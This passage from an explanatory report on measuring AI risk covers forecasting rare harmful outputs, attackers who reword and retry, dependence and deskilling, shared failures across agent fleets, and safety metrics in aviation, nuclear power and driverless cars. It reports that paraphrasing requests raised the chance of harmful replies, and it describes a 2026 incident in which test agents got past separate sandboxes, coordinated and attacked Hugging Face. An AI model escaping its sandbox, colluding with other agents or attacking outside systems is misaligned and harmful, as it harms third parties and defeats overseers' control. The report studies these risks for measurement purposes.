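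The same problem can arise with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat conversations that the collection marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from very small to medium-sized. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The test and deployment prompts in that case were a random split of the same set, so the error did not come from a change in users.

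On other measures, the forecast was often too high. Average forecasts for the length and toxicity of replies in WildChat exceeded the true values, apparently because these scores approach a ceiling that a straight-line forecast does not account for. For a measure of offensive words similar to the one above, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. A developer could not have known in advance whether the forecast would be too high or too low.

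Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They train it so that a line fitted to results from a small test set predicts its worst scores on a much larger one. In the password game, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely.

Their early attempts on the toxic prompts greatly improved the forecasts, but the models they checked no longer gave usable replies to ordinary prompts, and most of the output was asterisks. A gentler form of training left 79 of 80 ordinary replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of about 3. The largest model in any of these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether the approach would work on the biggest commercial models.

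### Is it better to guess too high or too low?

An estimate that is too low may hide a real danger, while one that is too high wastes effort on false alarms. Wu and Hilton scored their estimates with a penalty that treats these errors differently:

Penalty = true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, which is a problem because importance sampling often returns zero when its search finds no example. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer with a real product would not have.

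Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty for estimation errors that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also introduce a method that estimates a rare event's probability by breaking the event into a chain of likelier steps. If 1 in 10 of the cases that reach each step completes it, an event that takes six steps has a probability of 1 in a million.

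On Wu and Hilton's small models, this method usually did better than the strongest older one when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the best method depends on the use. An auditor checking for catastrophic failures may prefer the older method, while the newer, less biased one may be better where false alarms are a serious problem.

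### Attackers who reword and retry

The Anthropic experiments assume that attackers do not adapt, so each query is a fresh draw from the same pool. Real attackers can repeat a request or rephrase it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of both in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around safety training. For each request, they examined the model's most likely reply and then 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

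| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI judge decided which replies were harmful, and even rare mistakes add up over so many attempts. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of safe requests at least once. Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms were much rarer than this, at least for Olmo's replies, but some figures in the last column may still be too high.

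Rewording some requests had an even larger effect. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one insulting request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

Angell and colleagues estimated these tiny probabilities by using importance sampling on the model's replies. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collected harmful replies from it, and weighted each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose that half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and that the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The original's probability of giving a harmful reply is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method could estimate probabilities of about that size with 500 samples, while ordinary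 sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many for similar accuracy. It requires access to the model's weights, which most outsiders don't have for commercial models.

This removes one weakness of the Anthropic experiments, which mostly relied on the probability of a single harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates from 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests would have had versions in both groups. The second group was also little more than twice the size of the first. Forecasting the worst case in a real launch would be much harder.

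An attacker who adapts can be far more likely to get a harmful reply than someone who sends the same number of random queries. In the worked example, 1,000 random queries have about a 0.8% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. If an attacker finds one query at the riskiest 1-in-1,000 level, which has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful reply each time, and sends it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one is 63%.

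## How can integration and dependence raise risk without more use?

The average harm per failure, s, can rise while N and p stay the same, either because the system can act on more accounts, code or equipment (integration) or because people can no longer do the task themselves (dependence). Even a perfect forecast of the failure rate would therefore not be enough to predict how much harm the system does.

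### How far can one failure reach?

Suppose the medication assistant from the earlier examples answers 100,000 dosing questions a month for a group of clinics and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. Doctors read each answer before they write a prescription and catch 90 of the 100 mistakes, so 10 wrong doses a month reach patients. The clinics then connect the assistant to their prescribing software, just as its developer halves the failure rate. Now 50 wrong doses a month go straight onto prescriptions, and pharmacists catch half of them. Wrong doses reach 25 patients a month, 2.5 times as many as before, although the assistant answers the same number of questions and makes half as many mistakes.

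The connection removed a check. Integration can also let one mistake affect many people. If the assistant changes the standard dose in a template that doctors use for 40 patients, one error reaches all 40. But integration need not raise the total risk. If the clinics required a doctor to approve every prescription, and doctors still caught 90% of the mistakes, only 5 wrong doses a month would reach patients.

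Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat reach as a separate factor. They are researchers at the US Federal Reserve, writing in their own capacity, and they adapt a formula that banks use for losses on loans:

Expected harm = Probability of a harmful action × Severity × Blast radius

The blast radius is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action can reach. Severity is the harm left after people reverse what they can. If staff detect 80% of harmful actions in time and can undo 75% of those, they reverse 60% of the harm and 40% remains. If the agent speeds up so much that staff detect only 40% in time, they reverse 30% and 70% remains. The remaining harm rises by three-quarters without more use or more failures.

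The probability of harm covers a whole task, in which an agent may take many actions before anybody checks its work. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm per action, a task of 10 actions has about a 1.0% chance of at least one harmful action, and a task of 100 actions has about a 9.5% chance. Both count as one interaction if the unit is a task. Under the earlier formula for at least one failure, the probability grows slightly slower than the number of actions. Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula but describe the growth as faster.

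Multiplying three averages also underestimates the risk if the factors rise together. An attacker who hijacks an agent can make harmful actions more likely, delay their detection and activate permissions that the agent rarely uses. Suppose that 97% of an agent's tasks are ordinary, with a 0.1% chance of a harmful action that reaches 10 accounts. In the other 3%, an attacker raises the chance to 20% and the reach to 1,000 accounts. The average probability is about 0.7% and the average reach about 40 accounts, which multiply to 0.28 accounts per task. The true average is 6.0, about 22 times as many. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, which used less extreme but also illustrative numbers, the true figure was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

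### What does it cost to lose the fallback?

Suppose an AI service used by many organisations fails 10,000 times a year, and a failure does harm only at organisations with no manual way to do the task. The developer halves the failure rate, but meanwhile organisations lay off or retrain the staff who used to do the work, and the share without a manual fallback rises from 10% to 40%.

| | Before | After |
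|---|---|---|
| Failures per year | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of organisations without a fallback | 10% | 40% |
| Failures that do harm | 1,000 | 2,000 |

If a system produces half as many failures but the share of failures that cause harm rises from 10% to 40%, total harm doubles. A rise to 20% would have been enough to cancel the improvement.

In practice, a fallback rarely prevents all the harm, since doing a task by hand takes time. If organisations with a fallback suffer a tenth as much from each failure as those without one, total harm rises by 21% instead of 100%, and the break-even share is about 31%. Losing a fallback through dependence therefore matters most for tasks where the fallback works well.

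An organisation may also have a fallback on paper that no longer works. For example, a hospital can keep its staff and written procedures but lose the fallback if the staff are out of practice.

### Do people lose skills when they work with AI?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some doctors use AI software that marks suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

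Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review's search found no other study with direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after using AI.

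If the software caused the fall in detection, doctors at a hospital that loses it would find adenomas in about 224 patients per 1,000 colonoscopies, instead of the 284 they would have found if the hospital had never had it.

It is less clear that the software caused the fall. The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors may have influenced the result. There is a hint of this in the colonoscopies that doctors did with the software. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, their detection rate was 25.3% (186 of 734), lower than the rate before the centres had any AI. The gap is small enough to be chance, but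 if the software helps and nothing else changed, the rate should have been higher than before.

Other doctors accepted the result but interpreted it differently. In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". They argue that once a tool does a task reliably, doctors practise it less and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. In their view, this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of work with the software off.

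This is a reasonable defence of using the software, but it doesn't change how much risk dependence adds. Doctors find fewer adenomas when the software is down, whether they have lost a skill or moved their attention elsewhere.

In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues describe the study as hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials. They also point out that if using the software makes doctors worse without it, earlier trials that compared colonoscopies with and without AI would have made the software look more helpful than it is, because the group without AI would have done worse.

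*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors followed through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

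| | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, the figures in the last column were not significantly different from those in the first for either group. Three of the experienced doctors did better than before and three did worse. The trial can't rule out a modest loss, since its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

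Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both results could be correct. They measured doctors after the software had gone, whereas Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors who were still using it in their other colonoscopies. Any loss of skill might fade once doctors have to search unaided again. If so, the Norwegian result is a better guide to what happens when a hospital permanently stops using the software, and the Polish result to what happens in a sudden breakdown, because a breakdown affects doctors who were using the software the day before.

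Colonoscopy is also a single task that depends heavily on visual attention. Neither study shows how quickly people lose the ability to write a contract or fix a computer program.

### What outages can and can't show

An outage tests dependence directly because all users need a fallback at once. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API went down for about four hours after OpenAI installed new monitoring software that overloaded the system controlling its servers. The harm from an outage depends not just on how long it lasted but on how many customers had another way to work, which developers don't normally know.

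The best-known cost estimates concern other kinds of software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and an Australian news report put the likely cost to the country's businesses at more than a billion dollars. The outage is evidence about what happens when many organisations depend on one supplier, but not about AI. Losing a chatbot also disrupts a business less than being unable to start its computers.

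The timing of failures also matters. A service that fails 0.1% of requests might reject 1 in 1,000 at random, and users can try again. Or it might fail every request for nearly nine hours and work for the rest of the year. If requests arrive evenly, the failure rate is the same in both cases, but only users in the second need a fallback.

### When failures share a cause

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use AI systems to schedule operations, and that each hospital has a 1% chance a year of a failure that stops its operations. If the hospitals use separate systems that fail independently, there are 10 failures a year on average. If they all use one model, which has a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere, the average is still 10 a year, but there are 1,000 failures in about one year out of 100 and none in the others. The hospitals could also divide equally among four models that fail independently.

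| | 1,000 separate systems | Four models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 0.004% | 96% | 99% |
| Average failures in the worst 1% of years | 19 | 265 | 1,000 |

The last row gives the expected shortfall, the average outcome in the worst part of the distribution. Banks use it because an average over all years is a poor guide to whether they would survive a bad one.

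The average number of failures is not enough for the hospitals either, because a shared model has the same average as separate systems but a higher expected harm. With separate systems, between 4 and 16 hospitals fail in about 96% of years, and the others can take their patients. When all 1,000 fail together, no hospital can take the patients, so each failure does more harm. If a failure costs $1 million when other hospitals can help and $5 million when none can, the expected cost is about $10 million a year with separate systems and $50 million with a shared model.

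As with the new levee, experience is a poor guide to the shared model's risk. The model has a 90% chance of running for ten years without a failure, and hospitals may give up their fallbacks in that time, which would make an eventual failure worse.

With four models, a single fault can stop only 250 hospitals, but the chance that at least one model fails in a given year is about four times as high. This is probably worthwhile if hospitals using one model can take patients from hospitals using another. It works only if the models are independent, so a hospital gains little from a backup product that runs on the same underlying model.

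Real systems usually have some failures of their own and some that they share. If half of each hospital's 1% chance of failure comes from the shared model, about 5 hospitals fail separately in a typical year, and 1,000 fail at once about every 200 years. Adding more hospitals makes the share that fail separately more predictable, but Nagaraj and Lee prove, for a simple model of this kind, that it does not dilute the shared risk.

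### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had placed the agents in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments that should have kept them apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another anyway and about 700 took part in the attack. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the agents as having coordinated over several days.

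Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. In a summary published the day after the report, Greenblatt (2026) gives the same count of about 1,200 agents. The investigation was short and covered only the period that OpenAI had defined as the incident, but the investigators did not work for the company.

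The agents communicated and worked together, which is evidence that their failures were connected. The number that joined the attack would not prove this alone, because if each agent had a 58% chance of joining by itself, about 700 out of 1,200 would join without any communication. They were also all OpenAI agents in the same kind of test, so a shared cause probably explains some of the similarity. The counts don't show how much was due to a shared cause and how much to the agents' influence on one another.

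The incident also makes it hard to say what counts as a failure. It could be counted as about 700 failures among 1,200 agents (58%) or as a single attack. A developer that reported only the number of incidents would give the same figure for an attack by 700 agents as for an attack by one. Using the 58% to predict how often a single agent misbehaves in ordinary work would give an estimate that is far too high.

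This was only one incident, in a test where the agents' task was hacking, so it can't show how often agents in offices or hospitals will fail together. But it shows that separate sandboxes are not enough to justify multiplying failure probabilities as if the agents were independent.

### Can anyone measure the risk from a fleet of agents?

Nagaraj and Lee propose a framework for fleets, meaning groups of agents that one organisation or a whole market uses. It covers the agents' exposure, the controls that contain them, the causes of failure they share, and their influence on one another. It compares exposure with containment for each kind of harm:

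Gap = (reach × share of the reach in use) − (containment × share of containment that works in time)

For example, suppose an agent can issue refunds on 1,000 accounts, and staff can reverse up to 400 bad refunds a day. On a normal day, the agent uses 20% of its reach and staff have 90% of their reversal capacity available. The gap is 200 − 360 = −160, so staff could reverse 160 more. During an attack, the agent uses 80% of its reach and staff are so busy that only 40% of their capacity is available. The gap is then 800 − 160 = 640 refunds that nobody can reverse in time. Nagaraj and Lee would add up the gaps across the fleet and average the total over the worst cases.

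The subtraction makes no sense for irreversible harm such as leaked medical records, because nobody can take the records back. For such harm, the framework sets a maximum acceptable probability instead. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't lower this probability, and that an organisation has to remove the agent's ability to do the harm or break the link to the shared cause. Much of their conclusion follows from the assumption that a review can't intercept an irreversible action. That assumption is fair for an agent that acts within seconds, but less so where a person has to approve each action beforehand.

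The fourth part of the framework concerns influence. Suppose that each agent's harm goes up by a fraction λ of the average harm done by the others. The fleet's average is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − λ)

When λ is 0.5, the average harm doubles. Nagaraj and Lee also show that influence can connect failures even if every agent runs on a different model. If λ rises from 0.1 in normal times to 0.6 in a crisis, the multiplier on average harm rises from 1.1 to 2.5. Harm then increases across the whole fleet at once, even though the agents have only the crisis in common. Using different models in different hospitals would not prevent this.

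Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) that tested how much language models copy one another, using a task originally designed to test finance professionals for the same behaviour. The models relied on their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the humans, so they copied less. However, models told to maximise profit started to copy others when copying was profitable. Nobody has tested whether agents copy one another more in a crisis, and the result about different models depends on the answer.

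A harmful action can also spread from agent to agent. Suppose a compromised agent compromises 0.7 others on average through shared passwords and tools, and another 0.5 by persuading them. With only one of these routes, an outbreak would die out, because each compromised agent would compromise fewer than one other on average. With both, each would compromise 1.2 others, and in the framework's simplest network an outbreak that takes hold would eventually reach about 31% of a large fleet. A company that checked only the shared passwords and tools would wrongly conclude that outbreaks stay small.

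Companies could measure some of this today by listing what each agent has permission to do, which controls apply to it and how many agents run on each model. A standard measure of how concentrated the agents are on a few models is the sum of the squares of each model's share of the agents. The result is 1 if every agent uses the same model and 0.25 if the agents are divided equally among four.

The rest is much harder to measure. A company would need to know how often a shared model fails everywhere and how much containment survives an attack, and both involve rare events. It would also have to tell whether agents failed together because one influenced another or because they shared a cause. Nagaraj and Lee used simulations to check that the formulas follow from the assumptions, but they have not tested the framework on data from real agents. They call estimating the real numbers the central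 open problem, and their paper is preliminary. For now, the framework is more useful as a list of what to look for than for calculating a total.

### Measuring how well a society could cope

The fleet framework starts from the agents, but the harm also depends on the people around them. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a country's ability to withstand AI risks using indicators of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability means roughly what it does in the UN glossary. Coping capacity is what a country can do immediately after something goes wrong, and adaptive capacity is what it can do over years to reduce the risk. The glossary would put both under capacity.

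They worked out example indicators for two risks, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services | Population health and density |
| Coping capacity | Number of security professionals, speed of installing software fixes | Stockpiles of medicines, trained responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, security standards | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term planning |

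Most of these can be measured now, and some countries already publish the data. Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public sources. They identified possible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles and more cybersecurity staff, but did not calculate an overall score. Some of the data were out of date, and they found no cybersecurity index with enough detail. They also had no standard for how much capacity is enough. Many of their sources only ranked Australia against other countries, and a high rank doesn't show that a country is well prepared.

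The Australian trial tested only whether the data exist. Testing whether countries with better indicators suffer less harm from AI would require records of harm from many countries. The indicators also overlap, because hospital quality affects both how susceptible a country's people are and how well the country can respond, so adding the two scores could count it twice. Defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if a society did not respond at all would avoid the overlap, but Gandhi and colleagues decided that this would be too difficult to measure.

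The framework does not yet cover dependence on AI systems, though Gandhi and colleagues list over-reliance and the loss of skills among the risks that later versions could include. The colonoscopy studies suggest that doctors' performance without the software could serve as an indicator. A hospital that measured it regularly would know how well its doctors could manage if the software failed. A national figure would need many hospitals to take these measurements before a failure.

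## How do aviation, nuclear power and self-driving cars relate risk to the amount of operation?

Airliners, nuclear reactors and driverless taxis all fail rarely, and the people who run or regulate them state the risk per unit of operation, such as a flight, an hour in the air, a year of running a reactor or a million miles driven. Multiplying that rate by the amount of operation gives an expected total. Aviation and nuclear power also have decades of records, so people can check those totals against what happened.

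### One catastrophe per billion flight hours

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new airliner, the manufacturer has to show that its systems will very rarely fail in dangerous ways. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out how rare each kind of failure should be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
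| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were deciding how to certify Concorde. They started from an estimate that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours. Roughly 10% of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so the regulators decided that system faults should cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Because adding up every possible fault to check this would have been impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight hours.

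The European counterpart of the FAA document, *AMJ 25.1309*, says the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". The limit is each failure's share of a total, so an aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic failures, all exactly at the limit, would average one catastrophe per 10 million hours. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the world's large commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. A fleet of such aircraft flying that much would have about eight catastrophes a year from system faults alone. Boeing counted only 31 fatal accidents from all causes in the ten years to 2025, or about three a year.

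The FAA does not treat the limit as a target for the accident rate. With narrow exceptions, it prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. It also does not accept a calculated rate below the limit as sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

The FAA's definition in words takes account of scale. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the total operating life of all aircraft of that type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. At a rate of one per billion hours, the chance that a given catastrophic failure ever happens to any of them is about 7%. If the type flew a billion hours, the chance would be 63%. The definition in words therefore becomes stricter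 as a fleet grows, while the numerical limit of one per billion hours has stayed the same since Concorde.

The definition in words would be demanding for an AI model. An assistant that handles 10 million conversations a day handles 3.65 billion in a year. To keep the chance of a given catastrophic failure at 7% over that year, its failure rate would have to be about 1 in 49 billion conversations.

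### The forecast of a crash every week

The arithmetic of the levee example also applied to American aviation in the mid-1990s. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) put the US fatal accident rate at 0.3 per million departures. The rate had dropped sharply between 1950 and 1970, then stayed flat for two decades while traffic kept growing. The commission warned that the number of accidents would grow with traffic unless the rate fell. It cited Boeing's projection that, at the existing global rate, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015.

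The commission recommended cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years, which would reduce the number of fatal accidents unless traffic grew at least fivefold. Traffic was not expected to grow nearly that much. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, estimated in *Aviation Safety* (2000) that at an unchanged rate, fatal accidents in US commercial aviation could rise from six a year in the mid-1990s to nine by 2007. At one-fifth of that rate, the same traffic would produce about two.

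For private and other non-airline flying, regulators instead set a limit on the number of fatal accidents, at no more than 350 in 2007. There had been 354 in 1999, and the GAO criticised the regulators for asking so little of pilots. But the FAA expected these aircraft to fly about 19% more hours by 2007, so meeting the goal would require cutting the fatal accident rate by about 17%. A goal for the number of accidents gets harder to meet as traffic grows, whereas a goal for the rate allows the total to rise. However, people can meet a goal for the number by flying less, without making any flight safer.

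Published figures for how far US airlines got vary a good deal:

| Source | Reduction by 2007 | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (2007) | About 65% | Fatal accident rate |
| AeroSafety World (2007) | 73% | Estimated risk of fatal accidents |
| SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* | 83% | Fatality rate |

The middle figure is a model estimate. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint group of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions, scored past accidents by severity and estimated how much each of its safety projects would have reduced the risk of each one. Using a model was reasonable because, as the GAO pointed out, fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any single measure had worked. On any of these figures, the total should have fallen. Even with the smallest cut, 65%, traffic would have had to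 grow to almost 2.9 times its original level to cancel the improvement, and the GAO's projection implied growth of about 50%.

The team also calculated something close to p × s, the expected harm per unit of use. Accidents cost an average of $90 per flight, or about $1.05 billion a year across US airlines, and AeroSafety World reports that the safety plan was expected to cut the average to $32 per flight. Few AI developers could make such an estimate, because it requires an agreed list of past accidents and an estimate of the cost of each.

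Boeing's old projection of a crash every week did not come true. Between 2016 and 2025, the world's large jets had 81 accidents in which the aircraft was destroyed or never repaired, or about eight a year, although Boeing's present count leaves out some types of aircraft that the projection may have included. Boeing reports that departures rose by 22% from the previous decade and the fatal accident rate fell by 60%. Together these changes imply 1.22 × 0.4 = 0.49 times as many fatal accidents, and the number did fall by about half. The pandemic held traffic down for part of the decade, but departures would have had to grow 2.5-fold to offset the fall in the rate.

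### Three counts of the same year

Each year, several organisations publish the accident rate, the number of flights and the number of deaths together. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, does so in IATA (2026):

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37.9 million | 38.7 million | +2% |
| Accidents per million flights | 1.42 | 1.32 | −7% |
| Accidents | 54 | 51 | −6% |
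| Fatal accidents | 7 | 8 | +14% |
| Deaths on board | 244 | 394 | +61% |

In 2025 the accident rate fell but the number of deaths rose. The rate counts a tail scraping the runway, one of the most common accidents that year, the same as a crash that kills everyone on board. Two crashes accounted for 77% of the deaths. Because there are so few fatal accidents, the number of deaths in a single year depends heavily on chance. This is a reasonable argument for judging long-term trends by rates, as Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* recommends.

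IATA also publishes a measure called fatality risk, which rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights. It adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident, so a crash that kills all 20 people on a small aircraft counts as much as one that kills all 240 on a large one. This is useful to a passenger deciding whether to fly, who faces the same danger in either aircraft. Calculating the number of deaths also requires knowing how many people were on board.

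Other organisations count the same year differently. Figures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, come from its *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* and The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*.

| 2025 | IATA | ICAO | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
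| Flights or departures | 38.7 million | 38 million | 33.1 million |
| Accidents | 51 | 85 | 36 |
| Accidents per million | 1.32 | 2.2 | 1.09 |
| Fatal accidents | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Deaths | 394 on board | 387 | 67 on board, 16 others |

Boeing's death toll is so low because it leaves out Air India Flight 171, in which 241 people on board died. Investigators had not determined the cause when Boeing published its figures, and Boeing's rules exclude accidents until their cause is known. Boeing also counts only jets above a certain weight, whereas IATA includes turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines. All three organisations publish their counts of flights, so a reader can match each rate to its total.

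A definition can also come to cover different events without anybody rewriting it. Damage to an aircraft can qualify as an accident under IATA's rules if repairs cost more than $1 million, and IATA has not raised this threshold since 2005. Inflation has therefore caused less serious damage to count as an accident, which hides some of the improvement in safety. A developer whose automated grader becomes stricter over time would have the same problem.

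Aviation's certification limit is per flight hour, but Boeing calculates accident rates per departure because accidents correlate more closely with departures than with flight hours, passenger miles or the number of aircraft. A flight twice as long does not have twice as many take-offs and landings. The best unit for an AI agent may likewise be the one that its failures follow most closely, such as actions rather than tasks.

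### Core damage per reactor-year

Nuclear engineers state the risk of a serious accident as core damage frequency, the expected number of times per reactor-year that a reactor's fuel overheats badly enough to be damaged. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

Engineers calculate the core damage frequency of a single reactor, because observing it would take thousands of years. They list the events that could start an accident and multiply each one's frequency by the probability that every safeguard then fails. For example, a plant might lose its outside power supply once in 20 years. If the backup generators all fail in 1 of 1,000 such cases, and staff fail to restore power in time in 1 of 10 of those, this chain of events damages the core 5 times in a million reactor-years. Adding the frequencies of all such chains gives the core damage frequency.

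A common benchmark for existing plants is 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, with 1 in 100,000 for new designs. The world has roughly 440 power reactors, so the total follows directly:

| Core damage frequency | Expected per year, 440 reactors | Average gap between events | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.044 | 23 years | 36% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0044 | 227 years | 4% |

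A reactor that meets the first benchmark has about a 0.4% chance of core damage in 40 years of operation. If every reactor in the world had this level of risk, core damage would occur somewhere about once a generation on average. With three times as many reactors at the same level of safety, the average interval would fall to under eight years.

Power reactors have accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, that would mean about two cases of core damage. The best-known accidents are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors suffered core damage. Together these count as three accidents or five damaged cores, and a few lesser-known cases of fuel damage at early plants would raise either count.

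If two accidents were expected, three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time. If the average frequency over the industry's whole history had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more would have been about 0.1%, so the record rules out such a low average. The record is much weaker evidence about today's reactors, because operators and regulators made changes after each accident and some of the early plants have closed.

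Fukushima also shows how the calculation can go wrong. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each safeguard's chance of failure accounts for whatever started the accident. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. Treating the two failures as independent would have made the combination look far rarer than it was. Agents that run on the same model create the same problem, and there are no decades of experience operating them to correct the estimate.

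### Crashes per million driverless miles

Companies that run self-driving cars usually report crashes per million miles and compare the rate with that of human drivers. A 2024 study by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and the reinsurer Swiss Re made this comparison using insurance claims. Waymo's cars had two injury claims in 25.3 million miles without a human driver, while human drivers would be expected to have 26 over the same distance. That is about 0.08 claims per million miles compared with 1.03, or 92% fewer. Waymo has since driven more than 100 million driverless miles and published larger comparisons, which also favour its cars.

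The human figure came from more than 500,000 insurance claims over some 200 billion miles, matched to the areas where the taxis operated. Insurance claims include many minor crashes that police records miss. But liability claims mainly cover crashes for which somebody holds the car's owner responsible, so a crash that was clearly the other driver's fault may not count.

Two claims are also very few. A fleet with a true average of about seven claims over that distance would have about a 2.5% chance of having two or fewer. Even that average would be more than 70% below the human rate, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It is harder to tell whether the comparison is fair, because robotaxis are newer and better maintained and their operators choose where and when they run, while average drivers also cover unfamiliar roads in bad weather. The study partly addressed this by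 comparing Waymo with recent human-driven cars that had driver-assistance features, and the gap was still about 90%. But Waymo staff helped write the study, and outsiders lack the detailed mileage data needed to repeat it.

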